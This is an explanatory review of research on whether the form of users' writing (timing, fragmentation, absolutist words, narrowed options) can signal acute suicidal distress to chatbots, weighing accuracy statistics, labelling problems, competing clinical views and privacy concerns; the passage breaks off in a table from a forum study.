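# How Reliably Text Structure Signals Acute Distress in Users of Conversational Systems

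## What counts as acute distress and how detection is scored

Text-based detection of acute distress means trying to recognize from what a person types that they are in crisis and may come to serious harm. Some people in crisis write plainly that they are thinking of suicide, but others never do, so researchers have looked for signs in the form of the writing, such as its speed, its breaks, its use of absolute words and how few options the writer seems to see. If these signs were reliable, a chatbot could respond to a danger the user had not put into words. A chatbot that relied on unreliable signs would miss people who need help and treat many others as emergencies.

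OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) gives this as roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI's estimate leaves out anyone whose distress showed only in how they wrote.

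### Crisis, suicidal thoughts, self-injury and depression

Acute distress is a state of crisis, lasting hours or days, in which a person may come to serious harm. Suicide is one such harm, but someone can be in acute distress after a bereavement or an assault without any thought of dying. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan. Clinicians distinguish passive ideation, such as wishing not to wake up, from active ideation, which means thoughts of killing oneself. Imminent risk is a much narrower term for a high probability of a suicide attempt within hours or days.

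People also injure themselves without wanting to die. Alberdi-Páramo, Rodrigo-Holgado and Díaz-Marsá (2026), in *Suicidal and self-harm behaviors in emergency psychiatry*, list several purposes for this, including reducing overwhelming emotion, interrupting numbness and temporarily holding off suicidal thoughts. Such self-injury is associated with a higher risk of later suicide attempts. Even in an emergency room, it can be hard to distinguish from a suicide attempt because patients are often ambivalent and their intent shifts.

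Depression lasts for weeks or months and belongs mostly to what Alberdi-Páramo and colleagues call chronic risk, a lasting vulnerability, whereas acute risk is a recent escalation. Someone may need urgent help despite having no psychiatric history, and a patient with high chronic risk may currently be safe at home.

The difference in timescale matters for detection because suicidal thinking can rise and fall within hours. *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) followed 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for 42 days, questioning them several times a day and at times every ten minutes. Elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. Intent to act predicted later intent for only two to three hours, while the desire to die predicted later desire for about 20 hours. *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in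 Adolescents* (Großmann, Lühr and colleagues, 2026) prompted 51 teenagers in psychiatric hospitals seven times a day for a week and found that 42% of the variation in suicidal ideation lay within individuals rather than between them. A marker that reflects someone's habitual way of writing may therefore identify a vulnerable person without showing when they are in acute danger.

A marker of one state can be a poor marker of another, or be associated with lower odds of it. Studies usually report the evidence as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means the odds of the outcome rise with the feature, and a ratio below 1 means they fall. In the meta-analysis *A direct comparison of theory-driven and machine learning prediction of suicide*, factors drawn from hopelessness theory had odds ratios of 3.38 for suicidal ideation, 1.55 for attempts and 1.34 for death, though the estimate for death was too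 uncertain to distinguish from no effect. These figures are probably too high, because correcting for unpublished results reduced the combined estimate for all outcomes from 1.83 to 1.05.

*Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of chats from Sahar, an Israeli chat helpline: 312 that staff had judged to show imminent risk and 2,997 that involved suicidal thoughts without that urgency. Phrases describing depressive symptoms were associated with lower odds of imminent risk (odds ratio 0.813), as were phrases about emotional pain (0.872). A detector that simply looked for depressed language would therefore tend to rank the most urgent of these chats below the others. The model as a whole separated the two groups only moderately well. Both groups were suicidal, so depressive wording might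 still help to tell suicidal users from everyone else.

### Form and content

Explicit content is any statement in a message about suicide, self-harm, plans or intent. A structural marker is a feature of how someone writes. Four such markers have drawn most of the attention.

Tempo is the timing of writing. For example, a user might send "are you there" at four in the morning, repeat it twice within ten seconds and then send nothing for forty minutes. Any signal here is mostly in the timing, not the words. Fragmentation is writing in broken or poorly connected pieces, as in "called my brother. no. it was the, i can't. whole week like". Absolutist words allow no degrees, as in "I always ruin everything and nobody ever stays." A user with narrowed alternatives, which clinicians call cognitive constriction, sees few or no ways out, as in "Either they take me back or there is nothing left."

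That last message shows how form and content overlap. A program that counts absolutist words would simply count "nothing", while a clinician who reads "there is nothing left" would see a statement of hopelessness, and perhaps a veiled disclosure, and would ask about it. When a detector built on absolutist words does well, it may therefore be detecting either the style or the plain meaning of the sentences, and only a comparison that holds the meaning constant can separate them. Tempo is the easiest of the four to separate from content, because researchers can still measure it after removing the words.

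Linguists count grammar and tempo as formal features and vocabulary as content, so absolutist words would be content. The term "structural marker" is broader and also covers word style.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the research uses text from forums, helpline chats and phone keyboards. People write in each of these for different reasons, which limits how well a finding from one applies elsewhere.

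Forum users write to peers, often in one long post, and may want advice, company or just to be heard. Others in the same thread are there to comfort someone else. People who open a helpline chat have already decided to ask for help, and counselors can ask them direct questions, so explicit statements of distress are common. Helpline users are also a particular group. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service*, by Efe, Baldofski and colleagues, reports that users of krisenchat, a German messenger service for young people, were 17 on average, and that 83% of those whose gender counselors had recorded were female.

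Phone-keyboard studies record the typing rhythm of whatever volunteers write, from shopping lists to arguments, usually without keeping the text. The volunteers write for many different purposes and are not addressing the researchers.

Most people use a general chatbot to get something done, and a user in distress may ask for a fact or a draft letter without mentioning how they feel. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary alone but worrying when read with earlier messages, sometimes from a separate conversation. Users of a mental-health chatbot, by contrast, come to talk about their mood. The program often leads with set questions, which shape the length and wording of the answers, so an abrupt reply may mean only that the question called for a short answer.

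### How software reads a message

The simplest tools count words. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) looks up each word in a dictionary and reports the percentage of a text in each category. The dictionary that Efe and colleagues describe holds 18,711 words in more than 80 categories. They ran LIWC over 661,131 krisenchat messages and found that first-person singular pronouns made up 11.6% of all words. Users who wrote more negations were slightly more likely to have psychiatric symptoms recorded in the counselors' notes, with an odds ratio of 1.11. LIWC ignores context, so "never" scores the same in "I've never felt better" and "I'll never get out of this". It also counts "never" as a negation, so results for negations partly reflect the use of absolutist words.

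Researchers train a classifier on labelled texts, then test it on texts not used in training. During training, the program adjusts the weight of each feature so that its scores separate the labels as well as possible. It also learns any errors in the labels. The features can be word counts, typing speeds or a numerical summary of the whole text. Levi-Belz and colleagues used the frequency of phrases from 38 psychological categories. Because imminent cases were rare, they repeated those chats during training.

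A language model used as a judge needs no such training. It rates a text according to written instructions, and their wording can matter a good deal. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) had models sort 516 posts from a suicide forum into four levels of severity. With instructions in which a psychiatrist defined each level, the best result was 0.562 on macro F1, a measure on which 1 is perfect. The best ready-made moderation filter, a tool for flagging content that breaks a platform's rules, reached 0.395. The filter distinguished low from high severity fairly well but put too many posts in the top level.

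Language models that act as judges are also used to grade chatbots' replies, which is easily confused with detecting distress. Bentley and colleagues had clinicians and a language model rate how safely chatbots responded in 90 simulated conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the model and the clinicians' consensus. This is good evidence that a model can grade a chatbot's replies, but much weaker evidence that it can recognize a person in crisis, because language models also played the users and the clinicians gave their realism mixed ratings.

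### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a detector reads the messages of 1,000 users, 20 of whom are truly in crisis. The base rate is 2%. The figures in this example are invented.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 98 | 112 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 882 | 888 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of users in crisis whom the detector flags, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The six it misses are false negatives. Specificity is the share of users not in crisis whom it does not flag, here 882 of 980, or 90%. The other 98 are false positives. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged users who are in crisis, here 14 of 112, or 12.5%, so seven of every eight flags are wrong despite the 90% specificity. Machine learning papers usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

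The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a marker appears in crisis than outside it, and it determines how far a flag should move an estimate. Here the flag appears in 70% of crises and 10% of non-crises, so the ratio is 7. Before the flag, the odds of crisis are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 7 gives odds of 1 to 7, the same 12.5% probability as before. At the lower base rates of general chatbots, a flagged user would be much less likely to be in crisis, even with the same ratio.

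Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more crises but raises more false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that its own system has to tolerate some false positives to achieve useful recall. The AUC (area under the curve) measures performance without a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen crisis case scores above a randomly chosen non-crisis case, with 0.5 equal to guessing. The 1,000 users form 19,600 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.80 would mean that the detector ranks 15,680 of them correctly. Levi-Belz and colleagues report an AUC of 0.688 for the Sahar chats. The number of false alarms can't be calculated from the AUC alone, because it also depends on the threshold and the base rate.

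Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If absolutist words make up 1.5% of the text of people in crisis and 1.0% of everyone else's, with a standard deviation of one percentage point in both groups, then d is 0.5. This is conventionally considered a medium effect and would easily be statistically significant in a large sample, but it would make a weak detector. If the scores follow bell curves, a d of 0.5 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64, and a threshold with 90% specificity would catch only four or five of the 20 people in crisis. A d of about 1.8 would be needed to match the detector in the table.

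### What counts as a true crisis

Calculating any of these measures requires knowing who was in crisis. In practice, researchers rely on a reference label, which is a human judgment or recorded outcome used in place of the truth.

Forum membership is the easiest label to collect and yields the largest samples, but it shows little more than that a person took part in a community. In the Reddit data behind *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* (2021), 37 of 140 throwaway accounts belonged to people offering support. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) tested how models trained on such labels perform on real patients, though for schizophrenia rather than suicide. They trained separate models on followers of a support organization's Twitter account,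 on people who had announced a diagnosis, and on announcements that clinicians had judged genuine. Every model did well on data labeled the same way as its training data and poorly on patients, and the one trained on followers did worst.

A questionnaire score at least comes from the person concerned, and it can show degrees of severity. But Shani and Stade (2025) warn in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* that some respondents lack insight or tend to agree with whatever they read, and that depression scales may pick up general distress. The ninth question of the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, combines thoughts of being better off dead with thoughts of hurting oneself, and *Improving Suicide Prevention in Primary Care* points out that it never directly asks whether the patient wants to kill themselves. Questionnaires can also misrepresent how long a crisis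 lasts. The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, and even several questionnaires a day can be too few. Coppersmith and colleagues estimated that severe suicidal desire lasted 9.5 hours when they asked at intervals of hours, and 1.4 hours when they asked every ten minutes.

A counselor's rating is made closer to the event. Sahar's volunteers identified imminent risk during the chat, together with a supervisor, and their decision brought in the police or the child protection bureau. Three psychologists later reviewed 600 chats without seeing the volunteers' labels, and the two sets of judgments agreed at a kappa of 0.731, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The label therefore records a serious decision by trained people, but it cannot show that an attempt would have followed. Counselors also based their ratings on the same text that the detector analyzes, so a high score may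 mean only that the detector can predict what alarms counselors.

Clinicians who review transcripts have more expertise but are further removed from the writer. One psychiatrist labeled all 516 posts for Krishnan and colleagues. Two more relabeled 20 of them, and no two of the three labels for a post differed by more than one level. This suggests that clinicians can apply the definitions consistently, but the other 496 posts were labeled by only one person. None of the three could ask the writers questions. Shani and Stade regard a structured interview by a clinician as the gold standard for psychiatric diagnosis, and studies of anonymous text can rarely include one. The posts also all came from a suicide forum, so they can show whether a detector grades severity but not how often it would flag ordinary users.

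A later attempt or death is the outcome everyone wants to prevent, and the only one of these labels that shows what happened after the person wrote. It is also rare, so a study needs very many users to observe even a few cases, and anonymous chats are seldom linked to medical or death records. Those records miss unreported attempts and may misclassify injuries where the intent was unclear. Intervention also distorts the count, because a warning is scored as a false alarm if police reach the caller in time and no attempt follows.

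## Three views of what a message reveals

Clinicians and researchers disagree about how much a message can reveal about its writer. Some think the way people write reveals distress they don't state (the form view). Others look for what people say about wanting to die and judge it in context (the stated-intent view). Skeptics think no signal in text, whether of form or content, is accurate enough to act on alone. These views overlap in practice. A clinician might treat an odd run of messages as a reason to ask about suicide, rely on the answer, and still doubt that either the messages or the answer predicts an attempt.

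### The form view

Many people with suicidal thoughts keep them to themselves. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Revised Suicide Crisis Inventory (SCI‐2) in Germany* cites a meta-analysis that put nondisclosure at 50% to 60%, often because people feared the consequences. According to Galynker, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Suicide Crisis Syndrome*, up to 75% of people who died by suicide had denied any suicidal intent at their last meeting with a health professional. Some of them may have been telling the truth, since suicidal thoughts can first appear as little as 15 minutes before an attempt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualization From the Sensors to Suicide-Related Outcomes*, write that interviews held weeks apart often miss brief rises in suicidal thinking. A signal that people give off continuously, without being asked, would cover the time between interviews.

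Other people do disclose, but indirectly. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a message about "always walking on eggshells" around a man who frightens the writer. The message never mentions abuse, but a careful reader would suspect it. Proponents of the form view and the stated-intent view can agree about indirect disclosure, because the clue here is mostly in the meaning.

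The form view therefore needs a reason to expect distress to alter the writing itself. Aaron Beck, the psychiatrist who founded cognitive therapy, supplied one in his 1963 paper *Thinking and depression* (Beck Institute, 2026). Beck had noticed that depressed patients kept making the same reasoning errors, and he proposed that depression was partly a disorder of thinking. Arbitrary inference is reaching a conclusion without evidence, selective abstraction is taking one detail out of context and ignoring the rest, and overgeneralization is turning a single event into a rule. A Macmillan psychology textbook illustrates overgeneralization with "My boss doesn't like me; I will never be liked."

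Therapists now call these errors cognitive distortions and usually list about a dozen types, all of which involve exaggerated and rigid thinking. *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service* (ten Thij, Mérelle and colleagues, 2026), a study of Dutch helpline chats, summarizes the theory that depressed people hold unrealistically negative views of themselves, the world and the future, and that these views reinforce one another. One short sentence can contain several distortions. Someone who says "I will never amount to anything" is predicting the future, allowing no middle ground and taking all the blame.

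It is hard to turn one event into a rule without a word such as "never", "always" or "everyone", so someone who thinks this way should use more of these words whatever the topic. But Beck was explaining depression rather than acute distress. Even if the theory is right, it predicts that depressed people will use more absolutist words, and gives no particular reason to expect an increase during a crisis.

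Edwin Shneidman, an American psychologist who studied suicide directly, argued in *The Suicidal Mind* that suicide results from "psychache", or unbearable psychological pain, and that the most important thing to ask a suicidal person is "Where do you hurt?" The pain usually comes from a frustrated need, such as thwarted love or a loss of control. Shneidman called the agitation that goes with it "perturbation". According to a summary on the website Thor Projects, the more perturbed the patients became, the fewer options they could see, until suicide seemed to be the only one left. This narrowing is called cognitive constriction. *Symptoms of the suicide crisis syndrome and associated risk factors* notes that the Austrian psychiatrist Erwin Ringel had already made constriction part of a "presuicidal syndrome" in 1958.

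Another Macmillan textbook illustrates constriction with the words of someone recalling a suicide attempt: "There's only one thing to do." The speaker uses "only" twice more in the next few sentences. Shneidman thought "only" was the most dangerous word a suicidal person could use. Constriction has an advantage over Beck's distortions for detection. Shneidman tied it to agitation, which rises and falls, so signs of constriction in writing should follow the course of the crisis.

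Both theories could account for absolutist words. Knapp's 2026 glossary of suicide terms defines absolute words as those that "denote totality" and refers the reader to cognitive constriction. The definition comes from Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone, who counted such words on mental health forums in 2018. "Everyone hates me" and "there is only one way out" express different thoughts, so a word count that combines them cannot show which theory it supports.

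#### The suicide crisis syndrome

Igor Galynker, a psychiatrist in New York, has developed the most detailed account of the acute state. He and his colleagues have proposed a new diagnosis, suicide crisis syndrome, with five components. The DSM, the American manual of psychiatric disorders, has no diagnosis for an acute suicidal state. The last column below is an extrapolation from the syndrome's criteria to the four structural markers and similar features of writing, and is not part of the proposal.

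| Component | Proposed criteria | Possible trace in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Frantic hopelessness or entrapment | An overwhelming urgency to escape a situation that seems both unbearable and inescapable | Narrowed alternatives |
| Affective disturbance | Emotional pain, sudden spikes of negative emotion, extreme anxiety, or a new inability to feel interest or pleasure | Abrupt changes of tone |
| Loss of cognitive control | Persistent rumination, rigid negative thinking, a flood of thoughts that makes decisions hard, or failed attempts to suppress thoughts | Repetition, absolutist words, fragmentation |
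| Hyperarousal | Agitation, hypervigilance, irritability or insomnia | Bursts of fast typing, messages at night |
| Acute social withdrawal | Less contact with other people, or evasiveness with those who are close | Long gaps, short answers |

A person meets the criteria if they have the first component and at least one symptom from each of the other four. The criteria exclude states caused solely by delirium or confusion, and states that precede a physician-assisted death or a suicide meant as a political statement. In Galynker's wider model, the syndrome is the last of four stages. Long-standing vulnerabilities such as perfectionism come first, then a stressful event such as a romantic rejection, then a period in which the person sees their life as a story of defeat and humiliation.

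The designers deliberately left suicidal ideation off the list because they wanted a diagnosis that would still work when a patient denied having such thoughts or had not yet had them. A rival proposal, acute suicidal affective disturbance, describes a similar state of overarousal, rigid thinking, withdrawal and hopelessness, but makes suicidal intent a key feature. Specialists therefore describe the acute state in similar terms but disagree about whether a clinician can recognize it without hearing about suicide.

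The syndrome is the best theoretical support for the form view because it is a short-lived state with symptoms that could plausibly affect how someone types. But Galynker and colleagues assess it with questionnaires and a clinician's checklist, and researchers who have looked for it in text have mostly searched for phrases. Levi-Belz and colleagues used expressions such as "I feel so stirred up inside, I want to scream" to represent disturbed arousal in Israeli helpline chats. *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection* describes a word list based on the same theory. Both methods would detect people who describe their agitation but miss those who type in an agitated way while writing about something else.

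The syndrome may also not be specific to imminent risk. In an international survey of 5,528 people during the COVID-19 pandemic, the share who scored above the questionnaire's threshold ranged from 3.6% in Israel to 16.2% in Poland, and was 14.1% in the United States. Attempts within days are far rarer than that, so most of these people cannot have been at imminent risk. They may well have been in acute distress, which is arguably what a chatbot should detect.

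#### Words that writers barely control

James Pennebaker, a social psychologist at the University of Texas, makes a different argument that doesn't depend on any particular theory of suicide. In *The Psychological Functions of Function Words*, Chung and Pennebaker (2007) separate content words, mainly nouns and regular verbs, from function words such as pronouns, articles, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs. English has fewer than 400 function words, but they make up more than half of what people say each day. Speakers produce them in a fraction of a second and hardly notice them. They ask readers to guess how often "a", "an" and "the" appeared on the page they just read. Few people would know, although articles made up 6.6% of the chapter, compared with 4.0% of normal speech.

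They conclude from this that people have "virtually no control or memory" over their use of these words in daily conversation. If that is right, function words are hard to fake, and a person who writes that they are fine to hide their distress won't think to adjust their pronouns. Across several studies, people in negative moods used "I", "me" and "my" more often.

Chung and Pennebaker call the links between function words and psychological states correlational, and accept that a text's purpose and setting might explain some of them. They also allow that people may think briefly about these words when writing a letter. A chat message presumably falls somewhere between a letter and conversation, since the writer can reread it before sending. The American Scholar's *The Powerless I* raises a more basic objection. People have to use "I" to say something about themselves, so a high count may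 reflect their topic more than their style. Someone asking a chatbot for help with a personal problem will write "I" often, whether the problem is a divorce or a tax return.

The argument also covers less than its popularity suggests. Chung and Pennebaker's classes of function words include pronouns, such as "nothing", but not adverbs, such as "always" and "never". The argument therefore leaves open whether people choose absolutist words as automatically as they choose articles. Writers probably have less control over their typing speed, but the work on function words does not show how distress affects it.

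### The stated-intent view

A message such as "I can't do this anymore" may be about a job, a marriage or being alive, and its wording and rhythm could be identical in all three cases. Supporters of the stated-intent view think the system should ask which the person means, because the answer is more informative than any analysis of the original sentence.

The best-known tool for doing this is the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, an interview that many clinicians and researchers treat as the gold standard. It arranges suicidal ideation in five steps:

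1. a wish to be dead
2. general thoughts of killing oneself
3. thoughts of a method, without any intention of acting
4. some intention of acting, without a specific plan
5. a specific plan, with the intention of carrying it out.

The interviewer asks about behavior separately because some people act without going through the earlier steps. These questions cover past attempts, attempts that someone else interrupted, attempts that the person broke off, and preparations. The logic of the steps is that each one brings thought closer to action. A plan matters because it means the person has settled on details and a time, and it matters more if they have attempted suicide before. Levi-Belz and colleagues describe that combination as a sign of markedly higher near-term risk that calls for urgent intervention.

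This scheme does not use structural markers. Two people who write in the same frantic style would receive different ratings if one has a plan and the other is frightened of losing their home. Someone who calmly describes a plan in complete sentences would receive a severe rating, although an agitation detector would not flag the message. In the Israeli chats, phrases expressing a plan and intent were also the strongest indicator of the cases that counselors treated as imminent, though counselors are trained to listen for plans and intent.

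Asking about suicide may also help in itself. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) report in *Suicide risk assessment* that many suicidal patients want to talk with someone in detail about their suicidal thoughts. In a narrative interview, the patient tells the story of how the crisis came about, usually in about ten minutes. In an initial study, suicidal ideation fell further after such an interview than after a standardized risk assessment. In a meta-analysis of cognitive behavioral therapy, treated patients made fewer suicide attempts than control groups only when the therapy included a narrative assessment. These were conversations with clinicians, and in the therapy trials the interview was one part of a longer treatment, so the results are only suggestive for a chatbot that asks a single question.

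The stated-intent view doesn't require prediction. In what Teismann and colleagues call a severity-based approach, the clinician describes a patient's current suicidal thoughts, including how often they come, how long they last, how well the patient can control them and whether they have recently escalated. The clinician then follows a precautionary principle, under which doing nothing is unacceptable if serious harm is plausible but can't be quantified. Doctors likewise start assessing chest pain before they know whether the patient is having a heart attack.

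#### Language models as readers of context

Until recently, software could apply the stated-intent view only by searching for explicit phrases. Supporters of language models argue that the models can read a whole conversation as a clinician would. A user might mention losing a job, later ask for help with an affectionate letter to a sister, and then ask how to find a new home for a dog. Each message is ordinary, with no statement of intent or unusual style, but a reader who remembers all three might reasonably ask how the user is doing. OpenAI uses the same reasoning when it describes requests that become worrying only in light of earlier messages.

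Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work for the health technology company Verily, describe a filter in which a language model uses "clinical reasoning" to decide whether a message shows a crisis and of what kind. Their evaluation used only standalone messages, so it does not test whether a model can use the context of a whole conversation as a clinician does, though that claim is plausible. A language model wrote the 1,800 messages in the dataset they built for the evaluation, and 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright. They note that safety filters are known to fail more often in longer exchanges, and they call for tests on real conversations with many turns.

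#### What people leave out

This view's main weakness is that it depends on what people are willing to say. If half or more of those with suicidal thoughts tell nobody, even a perfect reader of stated intent will miss many of them. Between 11% and 17% of people who have attempted suicide report having had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand. Asking directly will identify some people who haven't disclosed suicidal thoughts, but not those who would deny having them.

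Suicidal ideation is also a weak predictor of later suicide. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* reviews several meta-analyses of this association. The odds ratio was below 3 among psychiatric inpatients and recently discharged patients. Among patients with mood disorders it was 1.49, an estimate too uncertain to rule out no association. Even a stronger association may not identify who will die by suicide. In a study of more than 80,000 people that Teismann and colleagues discuss, those who reported thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day were ten times as likely to die by suicide over four years as those who reported none, but their risk was still only 0.3%, compared with 0.03%.

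Supporters can reply that a specific plan for tonight is a much more precise measure than thoughts over the past two weeks, and that nobody should wait for a prediction before responding to such a plan. This argument is persuasive for people at the top of the Columbia scale, but less so for the much larger number who say something ambiguous and then say nothing more.

### The skeptical view

Skeptics would not be reassured by a machine that assesses messages as well as a clinician, because clinicians often misjudge who will self-injure. Teismann and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of how well clinicians predicted self-injury among patients leaving the hospital. Clinicians had rated 70% of the patients who later injured themselves as not at risk, and about 80% of the patients they rated as high risk did not injure themselves.

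*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) provides the broadest evidence. It combines 365 studies from 50 years of research, with 3,428 estimates of how well some factor predicted later suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome. No category of risk factor did much better than the rest, and accuracy had not improved over the 50 years. In a plain-language summary, Franklin and Ribeiro wrote that guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and that no known factor is right much more than 60% of the time. They concluded that the existing theories of suicide each explain only a very small part of its causes.

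This seriously weakens the hope that a single marker will identify people in danger, but doesn't rule it out. Nearly 80% of the tests involved five broad categories, including psychiatric symptoms, demographics, earlier self-injury and stressful events, and the average study lasted almost ten years. Such research could miss a factor that rises for three hours before an attempt, even if that factor were very informative. Franklin and colleagues acknowledged these limits and proposed using machine learning to combine hundreds of factors, an approach that had reached about 90% accuracy in early work.

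*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The positive predictive values below assume that 0.7% of patients die by suicide over a year, 2.1% harm themselves and 1.6% do one or the other.

| Outcome and study design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | Positive predictive value |
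|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 9% |

A cohort study follows a whole group of patients and records who comes to harm. A case-control study starts with people who have already come to harm and compares them with people who have not, often in equal numbers. Case-control studies tend to exaggerate accuracy, and the table is consistent with that, since sensitivity for self-harm falls from 82% to 46% in the cohort studies. The algorithms in the cohort studies missed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died. Spittal and colleagues conclude that machine learning does no better than the paper questionnaires it was meant to replace.

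Flags are often wrong in large part because the outcomes they predict are rare. Among patients just treated for self-harm, 16% harm themselves again within a year, so a flag for repeated self-harm with a likelihood ratio of 10 would be right 66% of the time. Suicide among patients discharged after self-harm has a yearly rate of 2%, and a flag with the same likelihood ratio would be right 17% of the time. In the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, it would be right 0.1% of the time. Spittal and colleagues also compared the algorithms with 12 standard requirements for a medical screening program and found that they met one and partly met another.

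Shorter time windows produce more false alarms for every correct prediction, although they are what matters in a crisis. Someone who will die in three months is still alive next week, so a warning about next week counts as a false alarm. Teismann and colleagues modeled a risk assessment with 56% sensitivity and 79% specificity in recently discharged psychiatric patients. For every suicide it correctly predicts, the assessment produces about 77 false alarms when the window is a year and roughly 4,600 when it is a single day.

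How much of this applies to chatbots is debatable. The algorithms that Spittal and colleagues reviewed worked mainly from medical and insurance records and predicted events over periods from 30 days to more than a year. A message contains far less information about a person than a medical history, but it is much more recent. More importantly, acute distress is much more common than suicide, so at the same sensitivity and specificity, a larger share of the alarms from a distress detector would be correct. Skeptics can fairly answer that companies and the public care about distress largely because of the deaths, and that a system that calls the police is acting on a prediction even if its designers don't call it one.

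Skeptics such as Spittal and colleagues still want every patient treated for self-harm to receive a needs assessment, help with the risks that can be changed, and proven aftercare. English clinical guidelines tell staff not to use low, medium and high risk categories to decide who receives treatment. These labels can harm patients, since one rated low may receive no follow-up and one rated high may lose freedom of movement or have trauma therapy postponed. For chatbots, this reasoning would favor making help easy for everyone to find. It would also allow a chatbot to ask a question in response to a marker, as long as the marker alone did not lead to anything drastic.

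#### Consent and surveillance

Even an accurate detector would raise privacy objections, and these are strongest against the form view. A person who writes that they want to die has chosen to tell someone, but a person whose typing has slowed has made no such choice and may not know that anyone is measuring it. Pennebaker's school favors function words because writers barely control them, but for the same reason users cannot decide what those words reveal.

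Consent in this area is often weak. Ten Thij and colleagues analyzed 71,148 chats from the Dutch helpline, whose users agree to research through its terms and conditions. An ethics board approved the study, and the researchers removed identifying information and reported only aggregate results, which is a reasonable standard for research on past conversations. Monitoring live chats to act on them is more intrusive because the system has to single out an individual. Someone who accepts terms and conditions during a crisis is probably not meaningfully agreeing to that. Phone studies can be even more intrusive, and Kim and colleagues include two that captured images of participants' screens.

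Monitoring could also make distress harder to detect. People often hide suicidal thoughts because they fear what will happen if they disclose them. Users who learn that a chatbot watches for signs of crisis may become more guarded, leaving less of the evidence that the form view and the stated-intent view rely on. Defenders of monitoring will say that saving a life outweighs a loss of privacy, but that depends on how often flags are correct and whether the response helps, because everyone who is flagged loses some privacy and only a few of them are in danger.

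### Where the views part

The form view first requires each marker to be more common in crisis than in ordinary writing, including writing by people who are angry, joking, tired or typing on a bus. Skeptics can accept that such differences exist between groups and still deny that they reveal much about an individual. The comparison group also matters, because a marker may distinguish people in crisis from the general public but not from people who are merely unhappy.

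A marker must also provide information that explicit content doesn't. If absolutist words appear mainly in messages that already mention suicide, a system that reads those messages properly gains little by counting the words. The fairest test would add the marker to a detector that reads explicit content and check whether it then finds more of the people in acute distress who never mentioned suicide. The stated-intent view predicts little or no improvement.

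All sides can agree on the error rates and still disagree about which are tolerable. Seven false alarms for each real crisis may be acceptable if a flag leads only to a gentle question, but very few people would accept that ratio if it leads to a visit from the police. Tolerance for missed cases depends on what the system replaces. A system that misses half of all crises could still be an improvement on a chatbot that detects none.

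These errors may affect some people more than others. Kim and colleagues point out that the same change in behavior, such as less social contact, can signal a crisis in one person and be routine for another. Chung and Pennebaker note that function words are the hardest part of a new language to master, which suggests that markers based on them will work differently for people writing in a second language. Relying on stated intent is also biased, against people who find it hard or dangerous to speak openly.

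Detection is useful only if acting on it helps. Proponents of the form view and the stated-intent view tend to assume that finding more people in crisis will improve outcomes. Skeptics doubt this, partly because several treatments for self-harm work without anyone first sorting patients by risk, and partly because a clumsy response could drive away people who had been willing to talk.

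## Whether absolutist words separate people in crisis from other writers

The case for absolutist words as a marker rests largely on one study of internet forums. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone (2018), in *In an absolute state*, compared posts by more than 6,400 members of 63 English-language forums and reported very large differences between suicidal-ideation forums and ordinary ones. Their averages are good evidence that these groups write differently, but the effect sizes in their abstract compare forums rather than people. The differences between individual writers are much smaller.

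### The forum study

The researchers brainstormed more than 300 absolutist words, kept the 22 most common and asked two clinical psychologists and three linguists to classify them. The judges rejected "anything", "need" and "needed", leaving 19 words: absolutely, all, always, complete, completely, constant, constantly, definitely, entire, ever, every, everyone, everything, full, must, never, nothing, totally and whole. The researchers then used LIWC, a word-counting program, to calculate these words as a percentage of each member's text, after subtracting common false positives such as "not completely" and "hello everyone".

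The study used only posts that started a thread and contained at least 100 words of continuous prose. This left out most of the people who were posting to comfort someone else, but the only label for each writer was still the forum they had posted in. The control group came from general forums, including ones for parents, students and pensioners, and from forums about asthma, diabetes and cancer.

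| Forum group | Members | Absolutist words, average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2,373 | 0.97% | 0.85 |
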